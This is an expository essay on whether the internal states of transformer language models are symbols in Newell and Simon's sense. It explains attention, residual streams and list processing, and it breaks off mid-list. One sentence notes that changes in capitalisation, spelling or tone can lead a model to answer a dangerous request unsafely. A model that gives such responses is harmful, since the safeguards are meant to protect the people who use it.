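# Whether the internal representations of neural networks are symbols under the physical symbol system hypothesis

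## The hypothesis and the internal states of a transformer

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated the physical symbol system hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the text of their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in March 1976: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine that produces an evolving collection of symbol structures, which are patterns built from smaller patterns that can stand for things. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence, natural or artificial, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon took the scope of human action as their standard for general intelligence, meaning that a system's behaviour suits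 its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They offered the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, like the biological doctrine that all organisms consist of cells, and allowed that it could be false.

In 1976, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly meant programs that manipulated lists. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), symbolic methods dominated the field from about 1965 until the early 1990s, after Noam Chomsky had argued against statistical models of language and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert against neural ones. In list processing, which dates from 1956, a list in the computer's memory could hold the addresses of other lists, and a program could follow those addresses, build new lists and rearrange old ones. Newell and Simon took the address as their model of how one pattern gives access to something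 else. They recalled that colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and found it strange that symbols led only to other symbols.

Newell and Simon cited as evidence programs of this kind from the same period, which played chess, solved puzzles and reproduced the steps that people reported when they thought aloud. They also counted the lack of a serious competitor in their favour, but the competitors they discussed were behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, not neural networks. There was little doubt about where the symbols were in a list-processing program, because a programmer had put them there, but no programmer writes the internal states of a neural network. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that neither the architecture nor the training of today's language models explicitly rewards the internal use of symbols.

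### Units, weights and activations

A neural network consists of many units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products. For example, a unit with inputs 1.0 and 0.5 and weights 0.4 and −0.2 has a total of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The unit then usually applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to other units. Designers arrange the units in layers. A layer's activations for a given input, written in a fixed order, form a list of numbers called a vector. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a sheet of paper, a vector of 512 numbers marks a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

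The word "neural" is mostly historical. It comes from a 1943 model of the neuron by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described their units in terms of propositional logic. Jurafsky and Martin remark that modern networks for language no longer draw on the biology.

A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. In the main stage of training, a language model predicts each next word or word-part in enormous amounts of text. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that Jurafsky and Martin describe, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion word-parts. The weights normally stay fixed after training. According to course slides from Vassar College (2025), a prompt changes only the context and the activations in the network. The weights therefore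 persist from one conversation to the next, while the activations are specific to each input.

### A short sentence in a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. How a transformer works is easiest to see with a short sentence such as *cats chase dogs*.

A program called a tokenizer first divides the text into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an identifying number. Common words often form a single text token, but less common ones tend to be split. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one widely used method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. Suppose that *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* each form one text token.

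The network then looks up a vector for each identifier, called the token's embedding, in a large table of weights. In the original transformer of 2017, each embedding had 512 entries. Because word order matters, the network also encodes the token's position. At this stage, the embedding of *dogs* is the same whatever the neighbouring words are, except for the information about position.

Next the three vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), describes this as a residual stream, an idea it credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position in the text has one running vector. Every component of a block takes its input from that vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. The vector at *dogs* after the sixth block is therefore the original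 embedding plus everything the six blocks have added to it.

Attention is the component that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position it computes three further vectors, using three matrices of weights. The query belongs to the position that is now being updated. The key of every available position serves for comparison with that query, and the value is what the position contributes if the comparison goes well. For position *i* the calculation is

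head(i) = Σ α(i,j) · v(j), summed over all positions j up to and including i,

where the weights α(i,j) come from the scores q(i) · k(j) / √d. Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the length of the query vector, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If *dogs* had scores of 2, 1 and 0 against *cats*, *chase* and itself, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and most of what attention added at *dogs* would come from *cats*. A transformer runs several such calculations side by side, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight.

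The sum runs only over earlier positions and the current one, so the vector at *cats* cannot depend on *dogs*. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word *it* refers to the chicken if the next words are "was too tired" and to the road if they are "was too wide". When the model processes *it*, neither continuation is available, and the vector may carry information about both the chicken and the road.

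After attention, a feedforward layer processes each position separately and adds its result to the stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every text token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. To generate text, the model selects a text token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

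Transformers already bear some resemblance to the machines that Newell and Simon had in mind. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest that attention can be seen as a form of memory addressing, since information at one position can direct the network to another. The comparison is loose, because an ordinary memory address picks out a single location, whereas attention blends values from many locations in varying proportions.

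### Which states might be symbols

People who ask whether a language model contains symbols can have quite different objects in mind. For a three-token sentence, a model with 12 blocks and vectors of 512 numbers has 39 residual-stream vectors, counting the stream before the first block and after each block. Those vectors contain almost 20,000 numbers, not including anything inside the blocks.

| Candidate | Example for *cats chase dogs* | What happens when the sentence changes |
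|---|---|---|
| Written token | the string *cats* in the prompt | it changes with the text |
| Single unit | the activation of one unit in a feedforward layer at *cats* | the unit stays, its activation changes |
| Whole activation vector | all 512 numbers at *dogs* after the sixth block | the vector changes |
| Direction in activation space | a line along which vectors shift when the text mentions dogs | the direction stays, the distance along it changes |
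| Bound role-filler pair | whatever records that *cats* is the subject | the pairing changes |
| Weights | the entries of the embedding table or of an attention matrix | they stay the same |

The simplest place to look for a symbol in a network is a single unit, and Keller and Eisenmann report earlier work in which some units respond to specific concepts. A network can also use a distributed representation, in which many units together encode an item and the same units help encode many other items. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. If the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], adding them gives [2.6, 1.5] for *dogs jump*. Both concepts contribute to both numbers, so neither number by itself stands for *dogs*.

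A whole activation vector usually combines many features. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the vector for "bat" may at first include both sport and animal features, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. If such a vector corresponds to anything in Newell and Simon's scheme, it seems closer to an expression, which is a structure made of several symbols, than to a single symbol.

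Directions lie between these two. In the small example, [2.0, −0.3] gives a direction for dogs, although it does not coincide with any unit. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out that it also makes sense to look for one direction across several layers, since all components add to the same running vector. McCoy and colleagues cite a well-known case from 2024, in which researchers found a component of a model's vectors for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. This is good evidence that the component influences behaviour, but it does not show whether the component can also combine with others in a structure, as a word does in a sentence.

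The vectors for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* have the same sum in any order, so addition alone cannot provide the structure that distinguishes *cats chase dogs* from *dogs chase cats*. The network also needs to record which item (the filler) occupies which position (the role). Cognitive scientists call this binding. A bound pair such as "*cats* as subject" is therefore a separate candidate symbol from the direction for *cats*. McCoy and colleagues argue that trained networks form such pairs, using a scheme based on products of vectors.

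Unlike all the other internal candidates, the weights hold what the network has retained from training and do not vary with the prompt. Someone who says that a model "has a symbol for Paris" could mean that its weights enable it to produce a certain state whenever Paris comes up, or that such a state is present now, which only an activation could make true.

The dispute concerns the states inside the network, since nobody disputes that the written tokens are symbols for their readers. Anderson and Perlis (2002), in *Symbol Systems*, define a symbol as a pattern that denotes, designates or otherwise has meaning, and *cats* on a screen has meaning for anyone who reads English. A fragment like "appiness" has no settled meaning of its own, but readers meet it as part of a word that has one. Agreement about written words does not settle the dispute about internal states, because Newell's *Physical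 symbol systems* (1980) treats the claim that the technical notion of a symbol covers the symbols people use every day as a further hypothesis.

### Types, tokens and representations

The distinction between types and tokens helps make the dispute precise. The letter *a* is a type, and the three a's in the word *banana* are tokens of it. Newell and Simon relied on this distinction when they described a symbol structure as composed of instances, or tokens, of symbols. A piece of a model's input is also called a token, so to avoid confusion, "text token" here means such a piece, and "token" alone means an instance of a type.

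Activations are harder to sort into types than written letters, whose type is usually obvious. The vector at *dogs* in *cats chase dogs* differs from the vector at *dogs* in *dogs sleep*, and after several blocks the difference may be large. Anyone who calls both vectors tokens of one symbol has to explain what they share and why the network's later processing treats that as the same thing. They might share a direction, in which case the direction would be the type and its presence in a given vector would be the token. But finding a direction does not by itself show that the network uses it this way.

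The other distinction is between a representation and a symbol. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature, but it is hardly a symbol, because the column has no separate parts that could be reused in another message. The written word "cold" can be reused, as in "cold soup", "not cold" and "colder than yesterday". On most theories of representation, a state can carry information and guide behaviour without being a symbol. Evidence that a network represents dogs is therefore not yet evidence that it has a symbol for dogs.

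Looking inside a neural network doesn't settle whether its representations are symbols, although people often assume it does. *Looking forward* (2025), a chapter on linguistic theory, observes that anyone who opens up contemporary language technology will find numerical calculations and not symbols, which is a fair description of what is visible. But someone who opened up a computer running a list-processing program would find only electrical states, and Newell and Simon counted that computer as a symbol system. Their definition requires physical patterns that play a certain part in a system, whatever those patterns are made of. Griffiths and colleagues accordingly describe a range of possibilities, from networks that simply implement traditional symbolic systems to networks so different that theories of cognition should drop symbols altogether, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere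 between.

The question is then whether the physical symbol system hypothesis gives any reason to call an internal state of a trained transformer a symbol in Newell and Simon's sense, and if so, which one. The candidates are a unit's activation, a whole activation vector, a direction, a bound role-filler pair and a weight.

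## What Newell and Simon meant by a symbol

Newell and Simon defined a symbol as part of a certain kind of machine, whereas people usually recognise symbols, such as letters, flags and road signs, one at a time. They defined it together with four other terms: expression, process, designation and interpretation. The definition takes up about a page of their 1976 lecture, and Newell expanded it in 1980 and again in 1990.

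### The five terms

A symbol is a physical pattern that can occur as a component of an expression. An expression, or symbol structure, consists of tokens of symbols in some physical relation, such as being side by side. A physical symbol system is a machine with processes that operate on expressions to produce other expressions, including processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. The machine exists in a world that contains more than its expressions.

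An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can either affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For Newell and Simon, the essence of designation was that the expression gives the system access to the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system, given the expression, can carry out that process. Interpretation in this sense has little to do with working out what a text means. In *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, a review of the two men's work, Augusto (2021) adds that interpretation needs no homunculus, a little person inside the machine who reads the instruction and obeys it, because the expression itself sets off the process.

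Newell and Simon used "physical" to mean that a symbol system obeys the laws of physics, so engineers can build one, and that its symbols need not be the ones humans use.

Newell and Simon introduced symbols in a sentence that mentions only their place in expressions, not designation. Anderson and Perlis object that, on this definition, it would be difficult to name any physical entity that isn't a symbol. The objection is fair if that sentence is the whole definition, since nearly any pattern could be part of some structure. But later in the lecture, Newell and Simon described symbols in their own sense as patterns that designate and have referents. On this fuller reading, a symbol must both be part of larger structures and give access to something.

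### A list in memory

A short list in a computer's memory can illustrate all five terms. Suppose the memory consists of numbered cells, each with room for two entries. A cell's number is its address. One entry is an item, which is either a word or the address of another cell. The other entry is the address of the cell where the list continues, or a marker for the end of the list.

| Cell | Item | Next cell |
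|---|---|---|
| 10 | *cats* | 27 |
| 14 | *dogs* | end |
| 27 | *chase* | 14 |
| 31 | *know* | 62 |
| 50 | *people* | 31 |
| 62 | address 10 | end |
| 80 | PRINT | 93 |
| 93 | address 50 | end |

Cells 10, 27 and 14 form the list *cats chase dogs*. The cells are scattered in memory, but each holds the address of the next. Another list starts at cell 50 and consists of *people*, *know* and the address 10. In a real list-processing program, the words would also be addresses that lead to further lists, but writing them out makes the example easier to read.

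The machine has a process called PRINT, which takes an address and goes to that cell. If the item there is a word, PRINT displays it. If the item is an address, PRINT works through the list that begins at that address before it moves on. Given the address 50, PRINT displays *people*, goes to cell 31 and displays *know*, then goes to cell 62 and finds the address 10. It follows that address to display *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*, then returns to cell 62 and stops. The full output is *people know cats chase dogs*.

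The number 10 in cell 62 is a token of a symbol, and the list that starts at cell 50 is an expression that contains it. The number designates another list, which includes cell 14. Suppose a process called REPLACE changes *dogs* to *mice* in that cell. Given the address 50, PRINT now displays *people know cats chase mice*, although cells 50, 31 and 62 have not changed. PRINT behaves differently because the number 10 leads it to the list that changed. REPLACE illustrates the other way an expression can designate an object, since it can use the number 10 to find the list and change it.

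The list at cell 80 illustrates interpretation. The machine has a process called RUN, which treats the first item of a list as the name of a process and the rest as that process's input. Given the address 80, RUN carries out PRINT on the list at cell 50. But if PRINT receives the address 80, it treats the same list as data rather than as an instruction, and displays *PRINT people know cats chase dogs*.

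### Designation relative to a process

Newell made the part played by the process explicit in *Physical symbol systems*, his paper of 1980. Augusto quotes the formula, which amounts to this:

X designates Y relative to a process P if P, taking X as input, behaves in a way that depends on Y.

Relative to PRINT, the number 10 designates the whole list *cats chase dogs*, because changing any of the three words changes the display. A different process, FIRST, might return only the first item of a list. Given the number 10, FIRST returns *cats* whatever cell 14 contains, so relative to FIRST the number designates the item in cell 10 and not the word *dogs*. Addition turns 10 and 10 into 20 whatever the cells contain, so relative to addition the number 10 does not designate the list.

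The same pattern can designate different things for different computations, or nothing at all, so nobody can tell what it designates from the pattern alone. Anyone who claims that an activation in a neural network designates something therefore has to specify the later computation for which it does.

Taken literally, the formula counts too many things as designated. What PRINT displays also depends on the power supply, since without power it displays nothing, but nobody would say that the number 10 designates the power supply. As the earlier remark about access suggests, PRINT depends on the power supply whatever its input, but on cell 14 only when its input leads there. If it were given the address of an unrelated list, it would display the same words whether cell 14 contained *dogs* or *mice*. A good test of designation would therefore vary X as well as Y.

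Newell also allowed X and Y to be far apart in time. In a passage that Augusto quotes, the machine creates an expression that depends on some entity. Later, a process takes that expression as input and behaves according to what it records. Suppose a camera films a yard, and a program adds the name of any animal it detects to a list stored in cell 14. An hour later, another program reads the list and locks the gate if it finds *dogs*. Its behaviour depends on dogs that may have already left. Newell called this "the great magic". At base, the machine can only get from an address to a cell, but with programs and stored expressions it can designate anything that a record can depend on.

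### The further requirements

Newell and Simon added five requirements of "completeness and closure". They had space only to list them briefly, but said that all five were important.

A symbol may designate any expression. In the example, the hardware ties the number 10 to cell 10, but nothing determines in advance what that cell contains. A recipe or a chess position could begin there, and cell 62 would then lead to it. A symbol can also designate an expression that contains it. If REPLACE changed the item in cell 62 from 10 to 50, the list would contain itself, and PRINT would display *people know people know people know* without end.

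This freedom applies only to single symbols. What a complex expression designates depends on its tokens and on how they are related. Once *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* have their referents, the relations between them determine which animals do the chasing. To have the dogs chase the cats, a program has to change those relations. It can do so without moving any words, by making cell 14 lead to 27, cell 27 lead to 10, and cell 10 the end of the list. If cell 62 then holds 14 instead of 10, PRINT displays *people know dogs chase cats*.

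The machine must also have expressions that designate every process it can carry out. PRINT, REPLACE, FIRST and RUN itself all need names that can appear in a list and that RUN can act on. If the machine could copy a list only when an operator pressed a button, it would fail this requirement, because no list could make it copy. Anderson and Perlis connect this requirement to learning, since a machine that can represent its own behaviour in expressions can also change that behaviour. If the item in cell 80 changes from PRINT to FIRST, the machine will do something different the next time it runs that list.

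The system must have processes for creating any expression and for modifying any expression in arbitrary ways. To change *dogs* to *big dogs*, the machine takes an unused cell, say 35, and enters *big* as its item and 14 as its next cell. It then changes cell 27's next cell from 14 to 35. All the other cells stay as they are. REPLACE could not make this change if it only put new words into existing cells. Newell and Simon thought one contribution of list processing was to add operations that build and modify structure to those that change content.

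Expressions must be stable, meaning that they persist until something explicitly modifies or deletes them. PRINT displays a list without deleting it, and *cats chase dogs* will still be there after the machine has spent an hour on something else. The symbol in cell 62 relies on this, because if the list at cell 10 faded after a few seconds, the address would lead to nothing, or to whatever the machine had put there since. A list would also be unstable if it changed as a side effect of work on an unrelated list, because that change would not be explicit.

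Finally, the system must be able to hold an essentially unbounded number of expressions. The word "essentially" is needed because every physical memory is finite. A memory of 1,000 cells, for example, can hold at most 1,000 separate lists at once. Augusto restates the requirement as the absence of any upper bound, which no actual computer could meet. A more reasonable reading is that the design sets no limit of its own. With more memory, the same machine can hold more lists, and lists can contain other lists to any depth.

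These requirements are closely connected to the universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine given a description of it. Newell and Simon called a physical symbol system an instance of a universal machine. According to Anderson and Perlis, Newell argued in 1980 that the two are the same.

Augusto illustrates such a description with a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes marks on a tape one square at a time. This one adds 2 and 3. The tape starts with two 1s, a blank and three 1s. The machine fills the blank with a 1, goes on to the end of the row and erases the last 1, which leaves five. It needs only five rules, one of which is that if the machine is in its starting state and reads a blank, it writes a 1, moves right and enters its next state. A list-processing machine could store each rule as a short list and use a general program to find the right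 rule at each step and carry it out. With different lists, the same program would imitate a different machine. For this to work in general, the list-processing machine must be able to create lists for any set of rules, keep them unchanged while it works and carry out what they designate, and it must have enough room for them.

### Why list processing suggested the definition

The adding machine follows rules for manipulating 1s, but no mark on its tape leads it to something stored elsewhere. The people who use it take the 1s to stand for numbers. Newell and Simon saw this as typical of the stages before list processing. Formal logic had treated mathematics as a game with meaningless tokens. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s mechanized this game and showed that a machine could run from a description, which Newell and Simon counted as half of the principle of interpretation. The other half came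 in the mid-1940s with computers that kept their programs in memory, where a program could be data like any other. The Eniac, an earlier electronic computer, had only twenty registers, too few to make this practical.

Random-access memory supplied designation, which had still been missing, by letting a machine go straight to any cell if it had the address. List processing built whole structures out of such addresses. John McCarthy's programming language LISP, created in 1959–60, then freed list structures from the details of particular computers, so programmers could work with lists without knowing which cells held them.

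Newell thought his own field had been slow to see the importance of this. In an extract from the 1980 paper on Port's course page, *`Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, he complains that researchers had treated list-processing languages as mere tools. He thought they often gave too little weight to how closely Lisp approximates a pure symbol system.

List-processing programs fit the definition so well because Newell and Simon wanted to set out what was already known about a familiar kind of system, not propose a new one. This makes the definition harder to apply to neural networks, because some features of list-processing programs may be essential to symbols while others may only be features of lists. For instance, an address in a list-processing program leads to exactly one cell. The 1976 definition does not require this, but it was true of every case that inspired the definition.

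### Symbols as access to distant structure

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell made access central to his account of symbols. In a chart that Augusto adapted from the book, symbols are "patterns that provide access to distal structures", meaning structures located somewhere else. Cell 62 in the example has room for only one item, so it contains the address 10 instead of a three-word sentence. A process that needs the sentence can fetch it from that address. Such a symbol is useful because it lets a process reach more information than fits where the process is working.

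The rest of the chart overlaps with the 1976 definition but differs in some details. A memory consists of structures that contain symbol tokens, and the system must be able to modify it independently "at some grain size". In the example, the grain is a single entry, because REPLACE can change *dogs* without changing *chase*. The chart replaces the requirement of an essentially unbounded number of expressions with "sufficiency", meaning enough memory and symbols, which a physical machine can meet more easily. The system must also be able to compose any legal structure and interpret such structures as operations.

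The new emphasis could change what a researcher looks for in a network. Under the 1976 wording, a symbol for dogs must let the system affect dogs or behave in ways that depend on them. A researcher using the 1990 wording would look for a pattern in one part of the network that lets a computation there retrieve a structure from another part. A state might meet either criterion without meeting the other.

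### What the definition leaves open

Newell and Simon called symbols patterns but did not say how sharply one pattern must differ from another. In a list-processing program, address 10 leads to *cats*, address 11 leads somewhere else, and there is no address between them. The voltages in the hardware vary slightly, but the circuits treat a whole range of voltages as the same digit. The symbols are therefore discrete because of how the machine responds to them. In a 1993 definition quoted by Anderson and Perlis, Vera and Simon required that one of the system's processes be able to compare two patterns and classify them as alike or different. This test is usable, but it does not settle how much a pattern can vary and still count as the same symbol.

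One reason to want symbols to be discrete is that they can then be copied repeatedly without accumulating errors. When a machine repeatedly copies a continuous voltage, small errors build up unless something restores the voltage to a standard value. Newell's identification of symbol systems with universal machines also suggests that symbols are discrete, since a Turing machine has discrete marks and states. But an ordinary computer implements its symbols with continuous voltages, so continuous activations do not by themselves rule out symbols in a neural network. It is less clear whether a pattern can be a symbol if it comes in degrees and has graded effects, such as a direction along which an activation vector can extend more or less far.

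It is also unclear whether designation needs the outside world. The number 10 designates a list in the same memory, and the 1976 paper explicitly allows symbols to designate expressions. But the paper's definition also places the system in a wider world of objects, and Anderson and Perlis hold that designation and interpretation connect the system to that world. Augusto goes further, arguing that without a wider world, symbols might exist as physical patterns but would lack the function that defines them.

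The example suggests that designating something inside the machine is separate from designating something in the world. The number 10 gives PRINT access to a list whether or not there are any cats. But nothing the machine does with its eight cells depends on cats, and it would work just as well if the word *cats* were *zorks*. Without the camera, the machine has a symbol for a list but none for cats. Likewise, a network could contain states that designate other internal states even if no one has shown that it contains states that designate things in the world.

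The hardest question is whether a single state can be a symbol outside a full symbol system. In the abstract of *Physical symbol systems*, Newell described the notion of a symbol as "internal to this concept" of a physical symbol system. Read strictly, this means that nothing is a symbol unless the whole machine is a physical symbol system. Suppose an engineer makes the memory in the example read-only and removes every process except PRINT. The number 10 in cell 62 still leads PRINT to *cats chase dogs*, so by Newell's formula it still designates that list. But the machine can no longer create or modify expressions, so on the strict reading it contains no symbols. On a looser reading, it contains symbols but is not a full symbol system.

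Anderson and Perlis conclude from Newell's definition of a symbol that almost anything can be one, since what matters is how a system uses it. They are right that almost anything could become a symbol, but it isn't one until a system uses it that way. A pebble could be a symbol if a machine used pebbles as addresses, but most pebbles have no such use.

On the strict reading, it also matters where the system ends. A shopping list on paper is not a physical symbol system, but a person with a pencil and a shopping list may be one. For a language model, the system could be the network during a single pass through its blocks, or the network together with the text it writes and then takes back in as input. The second has a memory that the first lacks. Newell and Simon gave no rule for choosing between them.

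Some of the requirements apply to a single state and others to a whole machine. For the whole-machine requirements, the conditions below describe what a state would have to do together with the rest of the network.

| Requirement | What a network state would have to do |
|---|---|
| Symbol | recur as the same pattern in different contexts and form part of larger structures |
| Expression | contain several such patterns in a relation that makes a difference to later computation |
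| Process | serve as input to a computation that produces further structures from it |
| Designation | enable a later computation to affect a particular object or to behave in ways that depend on it |
| Interpretation | designate an operation that the network carries out when given the state |
| A symbol may designate any expression | be free to designate whatever structure the occasion calls for |
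| Expressions designate every process | belong to a set of states that can between them call up every operation of the network |
| Free creation and modification | allow the network to build it and to change any part of it, including into combinations that are new to the network |
| Stability | last through unrelated computation until some operation changes or removes it |
| Essentially unbounded number | belong to a scheme that sets no limit on the number of structures apart from the available memory |
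| Access to distal structure (1990) | enable a computation in one place to retrieve a structure from another |

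## Whether the hypothesis implies that intelligent networks contain symbols

Checking a network's states against each of those conditions takes a lot of work, and the hypothesis seems to offer a shortcut. If every generally intelligent system is a physical symbol system, then a generally intelligent network must be one too, however little its activations look like symbols. The argument runs as follows:

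1. Any system with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system.
2. Some language models have general intelligence.
3. Those language models are therefore physical symbol systems, and contain symbols.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, since a physical symbol system contains symbols by definition. The argument uses only the hypothesis's claim that a physical symbol system is necessary for intelligence. The claim that such a system is sufficient wouldn't support the conclusion, because it allows other kinds of systems to be intelligent too.

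### The evidence that intelligence requires symbols

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, identifies two sources of evidence for the first premise. Humans, the one natural system known to show such intelligence, appeared to be physical symbol systems, and no other way of building intelligent machines had been nearly as successful as symbolic programs. In 1980, Newell listed work on neural networks among the attempts that had been far less successful than symbolic programs.

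The poor performance of neural networks was once part of the evidence that intelligence requires symbols. If some networks are now generally intelligent, that evidence is gone, so evidence for the second premise weakens the case for the first. Rosenbloom thinks deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, could completely overturn the case that intelligence requires symbols.

The answer also depends on how strictly one takes the hypothesis. Newell and Simon compared it to several scientific doctrines, some of which allow more exceptions than others. The cell doctrine covers all living organisms, while the germ theory of disease leaves out the many diseases that don't involve germs. Newell and Simon thought the germ theory no less important for that, because it gives researchers a kind of cause to look for, even if they don't always find it. If their own hypothesis is like the germ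 theory, it gives researchers a reason to look for symbols in an intelligent network but doesn't guarantee that there are any. Their explanation of "necessary" is stricter and allows no exceptions, but it says that an intelligent system "will prove upon analysis" to be a symbol system, and researchers still have to do that analysis for language models.

### Whether language models have general intelligence

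Newell and Simon treated general intelligence as a matter of behaviour, which people can recognise by its effects whether or not a human produces it. They took the scope of human action as their standard, so the behaviour must suit the system's ends "in any real situation". A language model's ends usually come from its user, but this doesn't rule out intelligence, because elsewhere in the lecture Newell and Simon wrote of measuring a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve "stated ends" despite variation and difficulty.

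There is considerable evidence that language models meet this standard. Keller and Eisenmann report that even GPT-3, an early transformer, solved written mathematics problems like those in school exams. Griffiths and colleagues mention a model that could write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and note that models are increasingly fluent in programming languages. These examples date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models can now do at least this much.

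It is harder to say whether success at many tasks amounts to success in any real situation. The relevant scope seems to be the range of problems that a system can handle with the means of action it has. A paralysed person who communicates by text can't cook a meal but still has general intelligence, so the same inability in a model that only reads and writes text doesn't show that the model lacks it.

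Unreliability is a more serious objection. According to Griffiths and colleagues, changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to give an unsafe response to a dangerous request. Newell and Simon counted the ability to handle variation as part of intelligence, and a system that copes with a request but not with a misspelled version of it fails to handle variation. They allowed for limits of speed and complexity, but a spelling mistake hardly makes a request more complex.

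Other sceptics doubt that skilful behaviour is enough. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a system does not represent the meanings of its symbols if its internal representations are connected only to one another, through statistical associations, and not to the world. The paper cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued in 2024 that language models do not understand language in any sense that would support general intelligence, though he acknowledged that it is unclear how they perform so well.

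This objection uses a different standard from Newell and Simon's. If a model with no connection to the world behaved appropriately across the full range of human problems, it would meet their definition of general intelligence, whatever it failed to understand. The lack of a connection would count against the premise only if it made the model's behaviour worse. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who defended the hypothesis in 2007, also rejected the complaint that it leaves out grounding and embodiment. According to Rosenbloom's summary, Nilsson answered that the hypothesis already includes them.

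The second premise is therefore plausible but not established. The range of tasks that networks can perform is a good reason to accept it, but readers who give more weight to reliability under small changes have some reason to withhold judgment.

### Symbols in the text or in the activations

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies to the whole machine and doesn't identify its symbols. Similarly, someone who knows that a sealed box contains a list-processing computer can infer that there are addresses somewhere in it, but not which wires carry them. A proof that a language model is a physical symbol system would not show whether its symbols are directions, bound pairs or something else.

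A language model's symbols might be in the text it writes rather than in its activations. A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then add these to get 408. The written 340 is clearly a token of a type, is part of a larger structure, and stays in the context while the model works out the 68. Keller and Eisenmann say that the text GPT-3 produced when it solved school problems resembled multi-step human symbolic reasoning. They contrast language models, which hold information as vectors, with SOAR, an influential model of human cognition that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols.

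If a model's symbols are in its text, the activations may only be the machinery that reads and writes them. Changing the 340 to 350 before the model continues would help test this. If the model relies on what it has written, it should then answer 418. If it still answers 408, it probably did not use the written number and may have used something in its activations instead.

The text alone doesn't meet every requirement, though. A language model cannot normally alter a text token in the middle of its context. It can write a corrected copy further down or use another program to edit a file, but in the second case the physical symbol system may be the model and that program together. A similar question arises for networks that play board games. Rosenbloom observed that, as of 2023, no network had mastered such games without an explicit search through possible positions. The search creates and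 combines structures, so the symbols could belong to the search rather than the network.

### The computer that runs the network

Every activation in a language model might seem to be a symbol, because the model runs on a digital computer. Newell and Simon said that their physical symbol systems bear a strong family resemblance to all general-purpose computers, and the computer stores every activation as a pattern of binary digits at some address.

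The symbols a computer uses to run a network are distinct from any symbols in the network itself. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.3. The computer stores digits that designate this number relative to its arithmetic, since the results of its addition and multiplication depend on the number. But the computer can move the digits to another address without changing the network. It can also store the number in a longer or shorter format, and the network will behave the same way as long as the rounding is harmless. Engineers could also build the network from analogue circuits that hold each activation as a voltage and use no digits. The digits therefore belong to one way of running the network. The activation might still be a symbol for the network, but only if the network's own later computation uses it as one.

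The same confusion is easier to see in a computer simulation of a storm. The computer stores a numeral for the wind speed at each point, and a program uses these numerals to calculate where the wind will blow next. The numerals are symbols, but their presence in the computer doesn't imply that the storm contains symbols.

The reply that activations are symbols because a computer stores them as digits also applies to networks that are not intelligent. If someone sets all of a network's weights at random, it will produce nonsense, but the computer will still store its activations in the same format. If those digits were enough to make activations symbols, the randomized network would have as many symbols as the intelligent one, and their presence would have nothing to do with intelligence.

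Newell and Simon accepted that a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, provided that someone specifies it. But they said that their hypothesis went far beyond this, because it made a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems. The claim that a symbol system could imitate an intelligent network, one multiplication at a time, is only the weaker claim about universality.

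A dictionary of programmers' slang defines a *Turing tar-pit* as a place where anything is possible but nothing interesting is practical. A language with a few primitive operations may in principle compute whatever the best computer can, but be far too slow and awkward to use. So although a list-processing program could simulate a transformer, we can infer little from that about how the transformer works or whether list processing is a good way to produce intelligence.

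Rosenbloom notes that a symbol system can in principle carry out numerical calculations with nothing added, because it is universal. But he adds that the original case for sufficiency also relied on the success of actual symbolic programs, and that numerical methods now work better for many problems. Nilsson answered the objection that intelligence involves non-symbolic processing by proposing to add numbers to the symbols. This amounts to accepting that a system's numerical processing can matter in its own right, even if a purely symbolic machine could reproduce the results.

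Just as a computer can run a neural network, a network could run a symbol system of its own, whose symbols might be directions or bound pairs. Examining the digits in the hardware would not show whether it does.

### The argument in reverse

Opponents of the hypothesis can use the same networks to argue that it is false. They hold that some networks have general intelligence without being physical symbol systems, so intelligence does not require such a system. Newell and Simon could not object to the form of this argument, since they held that only empirical evidence could count scientifically for or against the hypothesis.

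The disagreement comes down to three statements that cannot all be true:

- Every system with general intelligence is a physical symbol system.
- Some neural networks have general intelligence.
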